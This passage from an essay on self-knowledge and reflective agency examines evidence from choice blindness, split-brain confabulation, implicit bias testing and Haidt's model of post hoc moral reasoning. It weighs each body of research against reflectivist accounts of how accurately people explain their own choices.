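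The evidence is weaker for faces, which most of the earlier experiments used. In a second experiment, 23 people objected to 60% of the swapped faces at the time but identified only 43% afterwards. Of the 68 swaps they had not objected to, they later identified 20. But they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had pointed out during the task. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so a person may well have noticed a swap and been unable to find it on the sheet half an hour later. The test therefore can't show how many of the other 48 swaps people missed at the time.

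The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps than after correct pictures, whether or not the participant objected. The most important trials for determining whether anyone was truly blind to a swap are those that a person neither reported at the time nor identified later. The photograph experiment had only 16 such trials with usable recordings, too few to support a conclusion. In the experiment with faces, pupils did widen on these trials. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people noticed. An earlier team had found the same pattern and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. The measurements fit both views, since a person's brain could register a mismatch without her ever becoming aware of it.

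Grassi and colleagues describe their evidence for covert detection as conclusive, and for computer tasks with memorable pictures it nearly is. They are more cautious about the card trick. Someone at a computer can assume that she pressed the wrong key or that the program has a fault, but someone who watched the experimenter hand her the photograph can't explain the mismatch in those ways. She may blame her memory, or she may suspect the experimenter and be too polite to accuse him. Repetition also matters. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swapped photograph, though 31 identified it afterwards, and objections became more common with later swaps. The original experiment had three swaps, so its participants had less time to become sure that something was wrong.

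### Missing a swap while looking for one

Reluctance to speak up can't explain every missed swap. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and could press a button to say they had preferred the other face. The half who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them, and the half who were told to look for swaps still missed 24%.

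These participants had no reason to keep quiet about the swaps, since their task was to find them. Some may have been careless, as people in online studies often are. But the result makes it hard to believe that everyone in the earlier experiments secretly knew about the swaps. It also shows how much the usual figures depend on people not expecting a trick. The 2005 article predicted that most participants would spot the swaps at once if they were looking for them. That was roughly right, though participants still missed about one swap in four.

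People can also make the opposite mistake and disown a choice that was theirs. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked participants to drag a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials they forced the cursor toward the other face and also switched the two faces' positions, so that the participant ended up with the face she wanted after what felt like a wrong movement. According to Vogel's thesis, people rejected the face they wanted on 59% of these trials, with great confidence. Politeness is unlikely to explain this, since it would, if anything, have led them to accept the result. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by how their hand had moved.

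Petitmengin and colleagues wanted to know whether people who miss a swap have forgotten their choice or merely not consulted their memory of it. They repeated the card experiment with 30 students, but after one of the three swaps they left the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for between 17 and 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the participant to picture the two faces again and describe what she had done step by step, including where she had looked first, what happened next and how she knew that she had decided. He never asked why she had made her choice. She turned over the photograph only after the interview.

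Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) when they explained their choice in the usual way. These totals include swaps that people identified only when questioned at the end of the experiment. When they first saw the wrong face, participants objected 32% of the time after an interview and 10% of the time without one. The interviewer knew which cards he had swapped, though Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings and found no hints about the faces. Even so, the difference is impressive, because a half-hour delay should have made the original face harder to remember.

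The students could evidently remember more than they would have used in an ordinary explanation. Some described comparing the faces feature by feature, and one mentally laid a tracing of one face over the other. Others had imagined meeting the women and asked themselves which they would rather talk to. Petitmengin and colleagues infer from the detection rate that such descriptions are reliable, but this goes too far. The interviewer kept asking the students to picture the faces, and a student who remembered the face she chose could recognize that the card showed someone else, even if she was wrong about why she had preferred it.

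### A mistaken report or a new preference?

Suppose a participant, Karin, chooses a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman instead, and sincerely explains that she chose this woman for her hair. Philosophers have interpreted what went wrong in two ways.

On the first, the choice-error reading, Karin still prefers the blonde and is mistaken about her own choice. She attributes to herself a preference for dark hair that she doesn't have. The term "choice blindness" suggests this reading, on which she knows herself considerably less well than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who knew which stockings they had picked.

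On the choice-change reading, Karin chose the blonde, came to believe that she had chosen the other woman, and now prefers the other woman. She is right about her present preference, and her reasons for it are sincere, but she doesn't know that her preference has changed or that a card trick changed it. The philosopher Dominic Lopes defends this account of the face experiments, arguing that what people believe they chose determines what they then prefer.

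The best evidence for a change in preference is that when people choose again between the same two faces, they tend to pick the one that the experimenter led them to think they had chosen. Vogel found this even among people who had been looking for swaps, and in experiments on political attitudes the shift has lasted for at least a week. A slip of the tongue would not have such effects. It also seems reasonable to believe what people say they like now, unless there is a particular reason not to.

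But the change reading doesn't remove the error. The experimenter asked Karin why she chose this woman, and Karin hadn't chosen her. People in the experiments often answered in the past tense, so they were apparently trying to explain an earlier decision. And if Lopes is right, the mistake about the past comes first and produces the new preference. A person could therefore make the error and undergo the change within a few seconds, and an experimenter would find it hard to tell when the error ended and the change began. The interviews don't settle the matter either, because the students had spent half an hour recalling the right face before they saw the wrong one, which gave a new preference little chance to form.

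For many participants, there may be no fact about which reading is correct. Several people in the photograph experiment said the pictures were so similar that they had just picked one. Someone with no real preference has little to be mistaken about and little to change. The two readings differ more in the moral survey, where a person who marked the end of the scale presumably had an opinion.

### What each reading means for reflectivism

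If Karin is simply wrong about her choice, then people can give confident, detailed and sincere explanations that have nothing to do with their decisions. Such explanations would then not be evidence that people meet the accuracy condition. But the error doesn't show that Karin failed to meet it when she chose. The experimenter intervened after her decision, and she may have known exactly what attracted her to the blonde while she was looking at the two faces. In this respect the experiment is weaker evidence against the accuracy condition than the word pairs or the order of names on a ballot, which influence people before they decide.

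A different difficulty arises when the swap changes Karin's later choice. She knows what she now prefers, as one would expect on Moran's theory, since she has just considered the reasons for it. But she acquired the preference because someone handed her the wrong card, and she would never accept that as a reason for finding a woman attractive. The card bypassed her judgment much as the ballot order bypassed the voter's. If she now chooses the dark-haired woman again and cites the woman's hair, she is wrong about what moved her, and this time the mistaken reflection comes before the choice.

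The change reading also bears on reflectivism without the accuracy condition. For Korsgaard, to have a reason is to have an impulse that survives scrutiny, and Karin's new preference apparently survives hers. Her old preference would have survived too if she had received the photograph she chose. Scrutiny does little to order a person's behavior if whichever preference she happens to have survives it.

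Korsgaard could fairly answer that explaining a finished choice to a psychologist isn't the kind of scrutiny she means. Karin wasn't deciding anything, and nothing depended on her answer. This reply is less convincing for the people who argued against their own moral opinions, since considering whether a principle is right is close to what Korsgaard thinks reflective agents do. But participants in that survey rejected almost half of the reversed statements, and nobody knows how many of the others they noticed but didn't mention.

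## Split-brain and neurological cases

In choice blindness experiments, a participant who defends the wrong photograph may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Split-brain experiments seem to leave less doubt about what people know when they explain themselves. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They could prompt an action through one half and then ask a question that, in most patients, only the other half could answer aloud.

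### Showing a picture to half a brain

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibers that links corresponding areas of the left and right hemispheres. Surgeons cut it to reduce seizures in people with severe epilepsy that drugs don't control. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, recount that patients seemed remarkably normal after they recovered, so researchers needed special tests to find out what the operation had changed.

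The tests rely on how the eyes connect to the brain. When someone looks straight at a dot, what she sees to the left of the dot goes to her right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right goes to her left hemisphere. Researchers flash a picture on one side for a fraction of a second, which is too brief for her to look toward it. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum passes the information across. After the operation, most of that information stays in the hemisphere that received it. Since the left hemisphere controls speech in most people, patients typically can't name a picture flashed on the left. But they can often pick out a matching object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls.

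Gazzaniga and LeDoux's most famous patient was P.S., a boy who had the operation in January 1976. They showed him two pictures at once and asked him to point to the cards that went with what he had seen. The cards were visible to both hemispheres.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand it mainly controls | Right | Left |
| Card that P.S. pointed to | Chicken | Shovel |
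| Able to speak | Yes | No |

Both choices made sense. When the experimenter asked about them, P.S. said that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He could see that he was pointing to a shovel, but the snow scene had apparently never reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech.

P.S. could also read with his right hemisphere, so the researchers could give it written commands. When they flashed "stand up" on the left, he stood. When they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux, Michel and Lau call this pure confabulation.

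The experimenters knew what had caused P.S. to point to the shovel, whereas nobody could say what caused any one shopper's choice of stockings. The cause also came before the action, whereas the photographs were swapped after the choice. The order of names on a ballot is what Doris calls a defeater, a cause that the person would not accept as a reason if she knew of it. The snow scene is different, because P.S. would surely have accepted that a shovel goes with snow. His explanation was false, so he failed the accuracy condition, but he seems to have pointed to the shovel for a good reason.

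### The interpreter

Gazzaniga hypothesizes that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter," a system that automatically generates explanations of what a person perceives, remembers and does. Roser and Gazzaniga (2004), in *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds*, suggest that these explanations form a personal narrative. This may be why people feel like a single self, even though many separate and mostly unconscious processes produce their behavior. On this view, P.S. was already explaining his own behavior before the operation, which cut off some of the information he needed to do so correctly.

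An earlier explanation drew on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens causes them stress. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he hadn't decided to do, and inventing a reason relieved the stress. But LeDoux, Michel and Lau also report that he routinely reacted calmly to such events. His calm fits the interpreter hypothesis slightly better, since that hypothesis doesn't require distress, although a quick explanation might also have prevented the distress from showing.

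Roser and Gazzaniga also cite an experiment that didn't involve speech. Split-brain patients predicted, over many trials, whether a light would appear at the top or bottom of a screen. If the light appears at the top on a random 80% of trials, someone who always predicts the top will be right 80% of the time, while someone who predicts the top on a random 80% of trials will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Patients used the better strategy when responding with the right hemisphere and the worse one when responding with the left. Healthy people also use the worse one. Roser and Gazzaniga conclude that the left hemisphere looks for patterns even when this is counterproductive. The result connects the patients with healthy people, but predicting where a light will appear is very different from explaining one's own behavior.

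If healthy people have an interpreter too, they should produce explanations just as easily when they don't know the cause of an action as when they do. Johansson and colleagues found no clear differences between explanations of real and swapped choices, which fits this prediction. But the hypothesis also implies that people will explain themselves correctly when they have the right information, as Morris and colleagues' participants often did when choosing homes. It therefore doesn't predict how often people are wrong.

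The interpreter theory is also hard to test. According to Roser and Gazzaniga, researchers can observe the interpreter at work only when they cause it to make obvious errors by giving it too little information. So if a healthy person explains herself correctly, Roser and Gazzaniga can say that her interpreter had enough information. Smith and Miller had raised a similar objection to Nisbett and Wilson.

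### Denial of paralysis

Some people who are paralyzed on one side after a stroke insist that nothing is wrong with them, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. V. S. Ramachandran asked one such patient why she wasn't using her paralyzed left arm. She mistook her inability to move it for a decision not to, and explained that medical students had been prodding her all day and she didn't want to use it.

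Denial of paralysis is much more common when the left side is paralyzed, after damage to the right hemisphere. A wish to avoid a painful truth doesn't seem to explain this difference, since people paralyzed on the right have just as much to be upset about. Roser and Gazzaniga suggest instead that brain damage can destroy a person's awareness of a deficit along with the ability itself. Patients then explain the world using the limited information they have left, and what they say seems completely normal to them.

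Even so, the woman could have looked at her arm and seen that it never moved. The philosopher William Hirstein proposes that in such cases the brain first produces a false impression, and then the processes in the front of the brain that normally check such impressions fail to correct it.

In *Grounding responsibility in something (more) solid* (2018), Hirstein and Katrina Sifferd apply this account to healthy people. Someone who has borrowed money from a friend might tell himself he needn't repay it because the friend is wealthy, when he would really just prefer to keep it. They think people form such false impressions fairly often but usually correct them, in this case by remembering the obligation or realizing they are being selfish. They add that people tend to check themselves only when enough is at stake, so experiments on trivial choices don't show how well they can do it.

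Hirstein's account works well for Ramachandran's patient, who kept making a claim that almost anyone else would have dropped. It is less convincing for P.S., whose story about the chicken shed was consistent with everything that had reached his left hemisphere. Checking the story would not have revealed an error. He had taken part in many such tests, so he might have suspected that a picture had appeared on the left, but he could not have worked out that it showed snow. Similarly, Doris's voter might examine her reasons more carefully if the election mattered more to her, but she would still have no cause to think about the order of the names. The borrower can correct himself because he knows that he owes the money and would like to keep it. The account therefore gives more reason to trust people to see through their own excuses than to discover influences they have never heard of.

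### From a few patients to everyone

Much of this evidence comes from very few people. Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* reports that countless studies relied on about a dozen patients, and UC Santa Barbara reports that the operation has become quite rare. The patients also differ in their surgery, since surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some and other connections as well in others (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020, *Split-Brain*).

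Myers (1984) considers the patients' brains likely to be representative despite their long-term epilepsy, because they had no significant damage apart from the cut and the operation came well after the hemispheres had developed their separate functions. But P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients. At about age two, he had severe convulsions that began in the left side of his brain. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, report that his right hemisphere had greater language abilities than they had seen in any other split-brain patient. When they flashed the key words of a question on the left, he could answer by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. They warn that his case shows what can exist rather than what normally does. The "stand up" experiment depended on his right hemisphere's rare ability to read, though the snow scene did not.

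The stories have also changed in the retelling. According to the 1977 report, P.S. said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman, but when the researchers asked his right hemisphere what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race." The 2020 article, which LeDoux also co-wrote, gives the answer as "race car driver," a small change that turns an ambiguous phrase into a clear choice of job.

Another well-known case doesn't fit the simple account of the divided brain. Gazzaniga flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and, according to his account quoted in Discover, the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. But the left hemisphere, which mainly controls that hand, had seen only "face." In a similar test, Gazzaniga and a colleague flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. They first thought that his brain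 had combined the words, but concluded that one hemisphere had drawn the bow and the other had then added the arrow. Short anecdotes seldom include enough detail to rule out such possibilities. We also can't tell from the famous answers how often patients said they didn't know why they had done something.

### Divided perception and unified responses

More systematic tests have complicated the textbook account. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare pictures shown in opposite halves of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared on either side, and could respond with either hand or aloud. De Haan and colleagues add that one patient matched pictures to each other better when they appeared on the left, and to words better when they appeared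 on the right, however he responded. De Haan and colleagues also suggest that earlier patients who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant only that they couldn't identify or name it.

Pinto and colleagues concluded that these patients had divided perception but a single consciousness. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the two hemispheres might be coordinating by cross-cueing. For example, one hemisphere might move the eyes or face slightly, giving the other a clue about what had appeared. Information might also travel through deeper connections that the operation leaves intact, and each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. De Haan and colleagues, who come from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence doesn't settle whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two.

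Later work supports parts of both views. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient known as DDC was very poor at matching items across the dot but very confident in his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when a task forced him to work slowly and deliberately. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy*, compared three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut with one who still had the splenium, the section at the back. The three showed the expected separation between hemispheres, but the fourth performed as if his corpus callosum were intact. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, likewise found from brain scans that a small remnant can be enough to keep the hemispheres integrated. This makes the oldest cases harder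 to interpret, since researchers in the 1970s had no MRI scans to confirm how much the surgeons had cut.

Whether P.S. had one mind or two also affects what his case can show about self-knowledge. If he had two, as is popularly believed, the one that spoke was explaining a choice the other had made, so the case is weaker evidence about how other people explain their own choices. If he had one, he misexplained his own choice, and the comparison with healthy people, such as a shopper who misunderstands her own choice, is much closer. But then it is also less certain that he knew nothing of the snow scene, because he may have been aware of something he couldn't put into words.

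### The comparison with visual illusions

Hirstein and Sifferd compare confabulation to visual illusions. Scientists have cataloged perhaps hundreds of these illusions, which reveal a great deal about how vision works, yet people see accurately most of the time. Almost everyone has mistaken a stranger for a friend, but we recognize people correctly far more often. Confabulation may likewise reveal how people explain themselves without showing that their explanations are usually wrong. Hirstein and Sifferd suspect that researchers who spend their time studying errors will overestimate how common they are. They also doubt that Doris's theory can assess responsibility for a single act at the time it occurs.

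One good reason to share this suspicion comes from Enoch Lambert and Daniel Dennett, who point out in another commentary on Doris that psychologists don't bother to test whether people know they would prefer $1,000 to a pinprick. The published experiments leave out many explanations that are too obviously correct to study, so cases like P.S.'s don't show that most self-explanations are false.

But the comparison with vision doesn't show that most of people's explanations of their own motives are true. We know that vision is usually accurate because we can check it. Someone who misjudges a step will stumble, and a stranger mistaken for a friend will look puzzled. People have far fewer ways to check their explanations of their motives. Hirstein and Sifferd argue that if people were routinely mistaken about themselves, they would probably have noticed and relied less on self-knowledge. But they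 might not notice, because the same explanation can seem to fit opposite outcomes. Nisbett and Wilson's insomniac, for example, can blame stress for a bad night and credit it for a good one.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines appear to differ in length. Roser and Gazzaniga note that the illusion persists even when people know about it, but anyone who doubts the lines are equal can measure them. The closest equivalent for checking motives is a study like Morris and colleagues', which can measure only the influences the researchers thought to include.

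## Implicit bias and endorsed values

In the 1990s, psychologists began developing tests that promised an independent check on people's beliefs about their own attitudes. Instead of asking people what they think of a group, these tests record how quickly they respond to pictures and words. The company director in Bortolotti's example, who couldn't accept that bias had affected her hiring, might learn from her results that she was wrong about herself.

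### What the test records

The best known of these tests is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the race version, a person sorts faces as Black or White and words such as "excellent" and "evil" as good or bad. She has only two keys, so in the main blocks each key stands for both a kind of face and a kind of word. The table shows one of the two possible orders, with block lengths from Cummins and Hussey (2025), *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*.

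| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 2 | 20 | Bad words | Good words |
| 3 and 4 | 20 + 40 | Black faces, bad words | White faces, good words |
| 5 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20 + 40 | White faces, bad words | Black faces, good words |

*The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias* notes that White participants are typically faster and more accurate when White faces share a key with good words. The score, called D, is essentially the difference between a person's average response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of her response times, which measures how much they vary. If she averages 800 milliseconds in blocks 3 and 4 and 900 in blocks 6 and 7, with a standard deviation of 250, her score is 100/250, or 0.40. Scores can range from −2 to 2. Project Implicit, a website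 where anyone can take the test, used to describe scores from 0.15 as weak bias, from 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong.

The procedure measures how much harder one sorting task is than another, and that difference is not obviously a motive. But many White people who were slower with the second pairing said that they had no racist beliefs, and IAT scores generally correlate only weakly with what people say about their attitudes. The natural conclusion was that the test had detected attitudes they didn't know they had. Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji had already defined implicit associations as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience," a definition quoted in *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* If such a trace led a manager to reject a woman while he sincerely cited her lack of experience, it would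 be a defeater in Doris's sense. It would be more disturbing than the order of names on a ballot because it would conflict with the manager's values.

In *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, Berger cites evidence that IAT scores and stated attitudes differ more among people who are more motivated to avoid appearing biased. Some of these people presumably know about their attitudes and prefer not to mention them, so part of the gap isn't due to confabulation.

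### How much a score reveals

People who take the IAT twice often get quite different scores. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between the two scores at about 0.50. The standard error of a single score is roughly the standard deviation of scores across people multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the retest correlation. If the standard deviation is 0.40, the standard error is about 0.28, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.55 in each direction. A score of 0.35 could then reflect a true value anywhere from −0.20 to 0.90, or from a weak preference for Black people to a strong preference for White people.

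Cummins and Hussey estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each person's own responses. A score of 0.35 on the race test had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68, and a score of zero was compatible with moderate bias in either direction. These intervals are narrower, but they reflect only variation within one sitting, not changes in a person's score from day to day. Project Implicit has since changed the feedback it gives. Averaging over many people reduces the noise, so the test can still be useful for comparing groups, but the company director couldn't learn much about herself by taking it once.

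Scores are also weak predictors of how people behave. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* describes their ability to predict real-world discrimination as modest. A 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.10 between implicit measures and behavior toward social groups. If scores and behavior both follow a bell curve, someone who scores in the upper half has a 53% chance of being in the upper half for behavior, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The test's unreliability explains some of this weakness, but correcting for a retest correlation of 0.50 raises the 0.10 only to about 0.14.

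Small effects can matter across a whole society, and a slight influence may settle a close decision, as the order of names on a ballot does for some voters. But researchers know that ballot order influences votes, whereas a correlation doesn't show that an implicit attitude influences anything. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 492 studies that had tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. Many of the procedures worked, though usually weakly. They produced trivial changes in behavior, and the changes in scores did not account for them. One would expect this if the attitudes behind the scores do little to cause behavior. The evidence isn't conclusive, since most of the procedures were brief and took place in a single session, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that the IAT had uncovered the hidden motives behind everyday discrimination.

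### Fitting the job to the candidate

In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied discrimination more directly by examining hiring decisions and the reasons behind them. In their best-known experiment, people evaluated applicants for police chief. The researchers varied the applicant's sex and whether the applicant was streetwise or formally educated. Evaluators treated a qualification as more important for the job when a male applicant had it, but didn't do the same for women. They did not see the men as tougher or better educated than women with the same description. The evaluators who adjusted their criteria in this way also considered themselves more objective.

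This would be an awkward case for reflectivism because the evaluator does reflect. She asks what the job requires, compares the applicant with her answer and decides accordingly. If she says she chose him for his education, she is right that she considered it. But she doesn't know that she gave education so much weight because the person who had it was a man.

The finding did not replicate. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that combined materials from the police chief study and a 2007 follow-up. Uhlmann was one of the researchers, which makes it harder to blame the result on a hostile or careless replication. Beforehand, 194 scientists predicted the outcome. The table gives the average preference for male applicants in standard deviations, so a negative number means evaluators preferred women.

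| Evaluators | Scientists' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.357 | −0.128 |
| Women | 0.110 | 0.018 |

Of the 194 forecasters, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women, but the male evaluators slightly favored women. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the hiring criteria, though evaluators who thought themselves especially objective adjusted the criteria in favor of women.

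This last result could mean that Uhlmann and Cohen were right about how people rationalize and that only the favored sex has changed. For the accuracy condition, it wouldn't matter which sex an evaluator unknowingly favored. But these evaluators may have known they were favoring women. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favor women, and Tierney and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that men who recognized this kind of experiment overcorrected to avoid looking sexist. A man who does this on purpose knows his motive, though he might not admit it. Attitudes may also have changed since 2005, so the replication can't show that the original evaluators behaved differently from how Uhlmann and Cohen described them. Still, the original study had small samples and is now weak evidence that people unknowingly shape their standards to fit a man.

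### Predicting one's own score

In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict their scores quite well on five IATs, each comparing a different pair of social groups. They shouldn't be able to do this if the IAT measured attitudes that people can't detect. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 replications, all of which found the same thing. After a statistical correction, the average correlation between a person's predictions and her scores was 0.56. It was 0.61 in laboratory studies but only 0.37 online. The predictions were also more accurate than they would have been if people had only known how others typically respond.

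These correlations measure whether someone can predict the pattern of her scores, for example that her preference will be stronger on the race test than on the age test. She can predict the pattern correctly and still misjudge how strong her preferences are. According to Goedderz (2023), people underestimate and mislabel their scores, and the results often surprise them. Someone who ranked all five tests correctly can still be surprised if she expected a slight preference and got a moderate one.

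People might also predict their scores without introspective access, by reasoning from what they know about their culture, past behavior or stated opinions. The eight experiments in *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, with 6,794 participants in total, tested this by giving people new attitudes and shifting the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. On average, people's predictions followed their explicit attitudes. Individuals' predictions were still related to their implicit attitudes, but much more strongly when the two kinds of attitude agreed (0.38) than when they conflicted (0.11). People therefore seem to know least about their implicit attitudes when these contradict what they openly believe, which is when the company director would need to know about hers.

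A smaller study suggests that people don't always depend on such reasoning. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed some of their 204 participants an unfamiliar stimulus 30 times, too briefly for them to see it consciously, and never showed it to the rest. Only the exposed participants could predict their implicit evaluation of it. They couldn't have reasoned from exposures they hadn't noticed, though they may have felt that the stimulus was oddly pleasant and based their prediction on that. It is debatable whether that would be introspection or an inference from a feeling.

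The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behavior. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that people can't observe how they behave on a test they haven't taken yet. But this isn't a strong objection, since people can predict how they will behave from how they have behaved before. A man who has often felt tense around a certain group can predict his score on the test without looking inward.

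For the accuracy condition, how people get this knowledge matters less than whether they use it. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found in six studies that people who predicted their responses to pictures of minority groups became more willing to acknowledge their biases. Like the participants who told Morris and colleagues how much they cared about kitchens and traffic, they knew more about themselves than one might expect once someone asked the right question. But usually nobody asks managers such a question when they are choosing between applicants.

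### Attitude, influence and conflict

People who can predict their score on an implicit bias test may still not know why they rejected an applicant. Suppose a manager, Helen, rejects a woman and says that the applicant lacked experience. Helen might be unaware that she has an implicit preference for men, that this preference affected her decision, or that it conflicts with her values. Researchers and their critics often call all three kinds of unawareness "unconscious bias," but they have different consequences for reflective agency.

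If Helen doesn't know about the preference but it had no effect on her decision, her explanation may still be correct, which is all the accuracy condition requires. She may also know about the preference, having predicted her IAT score accurately, and regret it, yet not realize that it was decisive in this case. Then she has misidentified what moved her and fails the accuracy condition. So of the three, unawareness of influence is the direct threat to accuracy. In a passage that Berger discusses, Holroyd points out that people are often unaware of the effects of their explicit attitudes as well. This is true, but Helen doesn't need to know all the effects of her preference, only whether it decided this case.

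Helen might instead realize that she rejected the woman because she finds men easier to work with. She thinks of this as a concern for the team and has never noticed that it conflicts with her belief in equal treatment. She is right about her motive, so she meets the accuracy condition. But her reflection has failed to do what Korsgaard says it should, which is to test whether a desire is really a reason to act. People may overlook such conflicts less often than this example suggests. Berger cites a study in which more than half of the people taking IATs noticed that they had not responded as they thought they should. But noticing a slow response on a test is easier than noticing that one has judged an applicant unfairly.

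The evidence is weakest for unawareness of influence. Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022) argues that 30 years of research have produced no evidence that people can act in a biased way without being aware of it. IAT scores can't refute this strong claim, because they don't show what caused any particular decision. Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment came closer, but it failed to replicate. The word pairs and the order of names on a ballot are better evidence against the accuracy condition, though these influences matter much less to people's values.

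Even so, partial awareness of an attitude doesn't show that people meet the condition. Like the women in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, Helen saw only one version of the applicant, so she can't easily tell whether the applicant's sex made the difference. Since Doris's skeptical argument needs such influences only to be hard to rule out, Helen's knowledge of her preference gives her a specific reason to doubt her explanation. (Whether anyone may blame her for the decision is a separate matter.)

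Her knowledge also gives her an advantage over Doris's voter, who had no reason to think about the order of the names. Helen can decide what the job requires before she learns who has applied. Uhlmann and Cohen reported that this eliminated discrimination in their experiments. Given what happened to their main finding, a study of child care that Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed is better evidence that the method works. Participants tended to reject the methods of research that contradicted their beliefs about day care, but not if they had said which method they trusted before seeing the results.

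## Reasoning that comes after the judgment

People who attack a study's methods only after seeing its results have judged it before looking for reasons. Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that most moral reasoning works this way. In his social intuitionist model, a moral judgment usually comes from an intuition, a sudden sense that something is right or wrong, without any awareness of weighing evidence. If asked for reasons, the person looks for arguments that support what she already thinks, as a lawyer would for a client, although she feels she has weighed the case like a judge.

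### From one person's intuition to another's

The model has six links between intuition, judgment and reasoning, and two of them run from one person (A) to another (B).

| Link | Direction | How often, according to Haidt |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive judgment | A's intuition → A's judgment | Usually |
| Post hoc reasoning | A's judgment → A's reasoning | When A has to justify the judgment |
| Reasoned persuasion | A's reasoning → B's intuition | In discussions, though it seldom succeeds |
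| Social persuasion | A's judgment → B's intuition | Often, especially between friends |
| Reasoned judgment | A's reasoning → A's judgment | Rarely |
| Private reflection | A's reasoning → a new intuition in A | Occasionally |

Suppose a friend complains to Ana that Robert has treated her badly. Ana likes her friend and feels at once that Robert was wrong. When Ben asks her why, she says Robert broke a promise, which she hadn't thought about until then. Her reasoning hasn't changed her own mind, but it may change Ben's. If he remembers how he felt when someone broke a promise to him, Robert's behavior may suddenly strike him as cruel. Haidt thinks moral arguments persuade people by prompting new intuitions like this one, not by logical force.

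Ana can also change her own mind. She might imagine the quarrel from Robert's side and feel sorry for him, or follow an argument to a conclusion that goes against her feelings. Haidt thinks people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition unless it was weak. If it was strong, they may state the reasoned conclusion and go on feeling the same way. So in his model reasoning can change judgments, but mostly other people's. Haidt is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he notes that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

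His explanation of where the reasons come from extends Nisbett and Wilson's. People explain their choices with theories about what usually causes such choices, and they justify their moral judgments with norms from their culture. Young children, for example, often say that an act is wrong because it gets punished. But they also say that hitting is wrong even if no one punishes it, so they can't be applying that rule.

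Haidt drew much of his evidence from research on other kinds of judgment, and he presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, notes that most research on biased reasoning concerns people's flattering beliefs about themselves. Someone judging a stranger's conduct has less to gain from a particular answer. But the review finds that moral judgments can bias later reasoning even when people have no personal stake.

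A reason can be a good one even if it comes after the judgment it supports. A doctor may feel at first sight that a patient is seriously ill and then request a blood test. If a normal result would change her mind, her judgment now depends on the test, even though it began as a hunch. A reflectivist could reasonably count it as ordered by reflection. Haidt's model is a much greater threat to reflectivism if people would keep their verdicts even when their reasons turned out to be wrong.

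### Moral dumbfounding

In 2000, Haidt and two colleagues tried to rule out the reasons people give for a moral judgment. They told 31 students at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on vacation in France. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that this was wrong. When the students mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many people eventually admit that they can't explain their verdict and "just know it's wrong." Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

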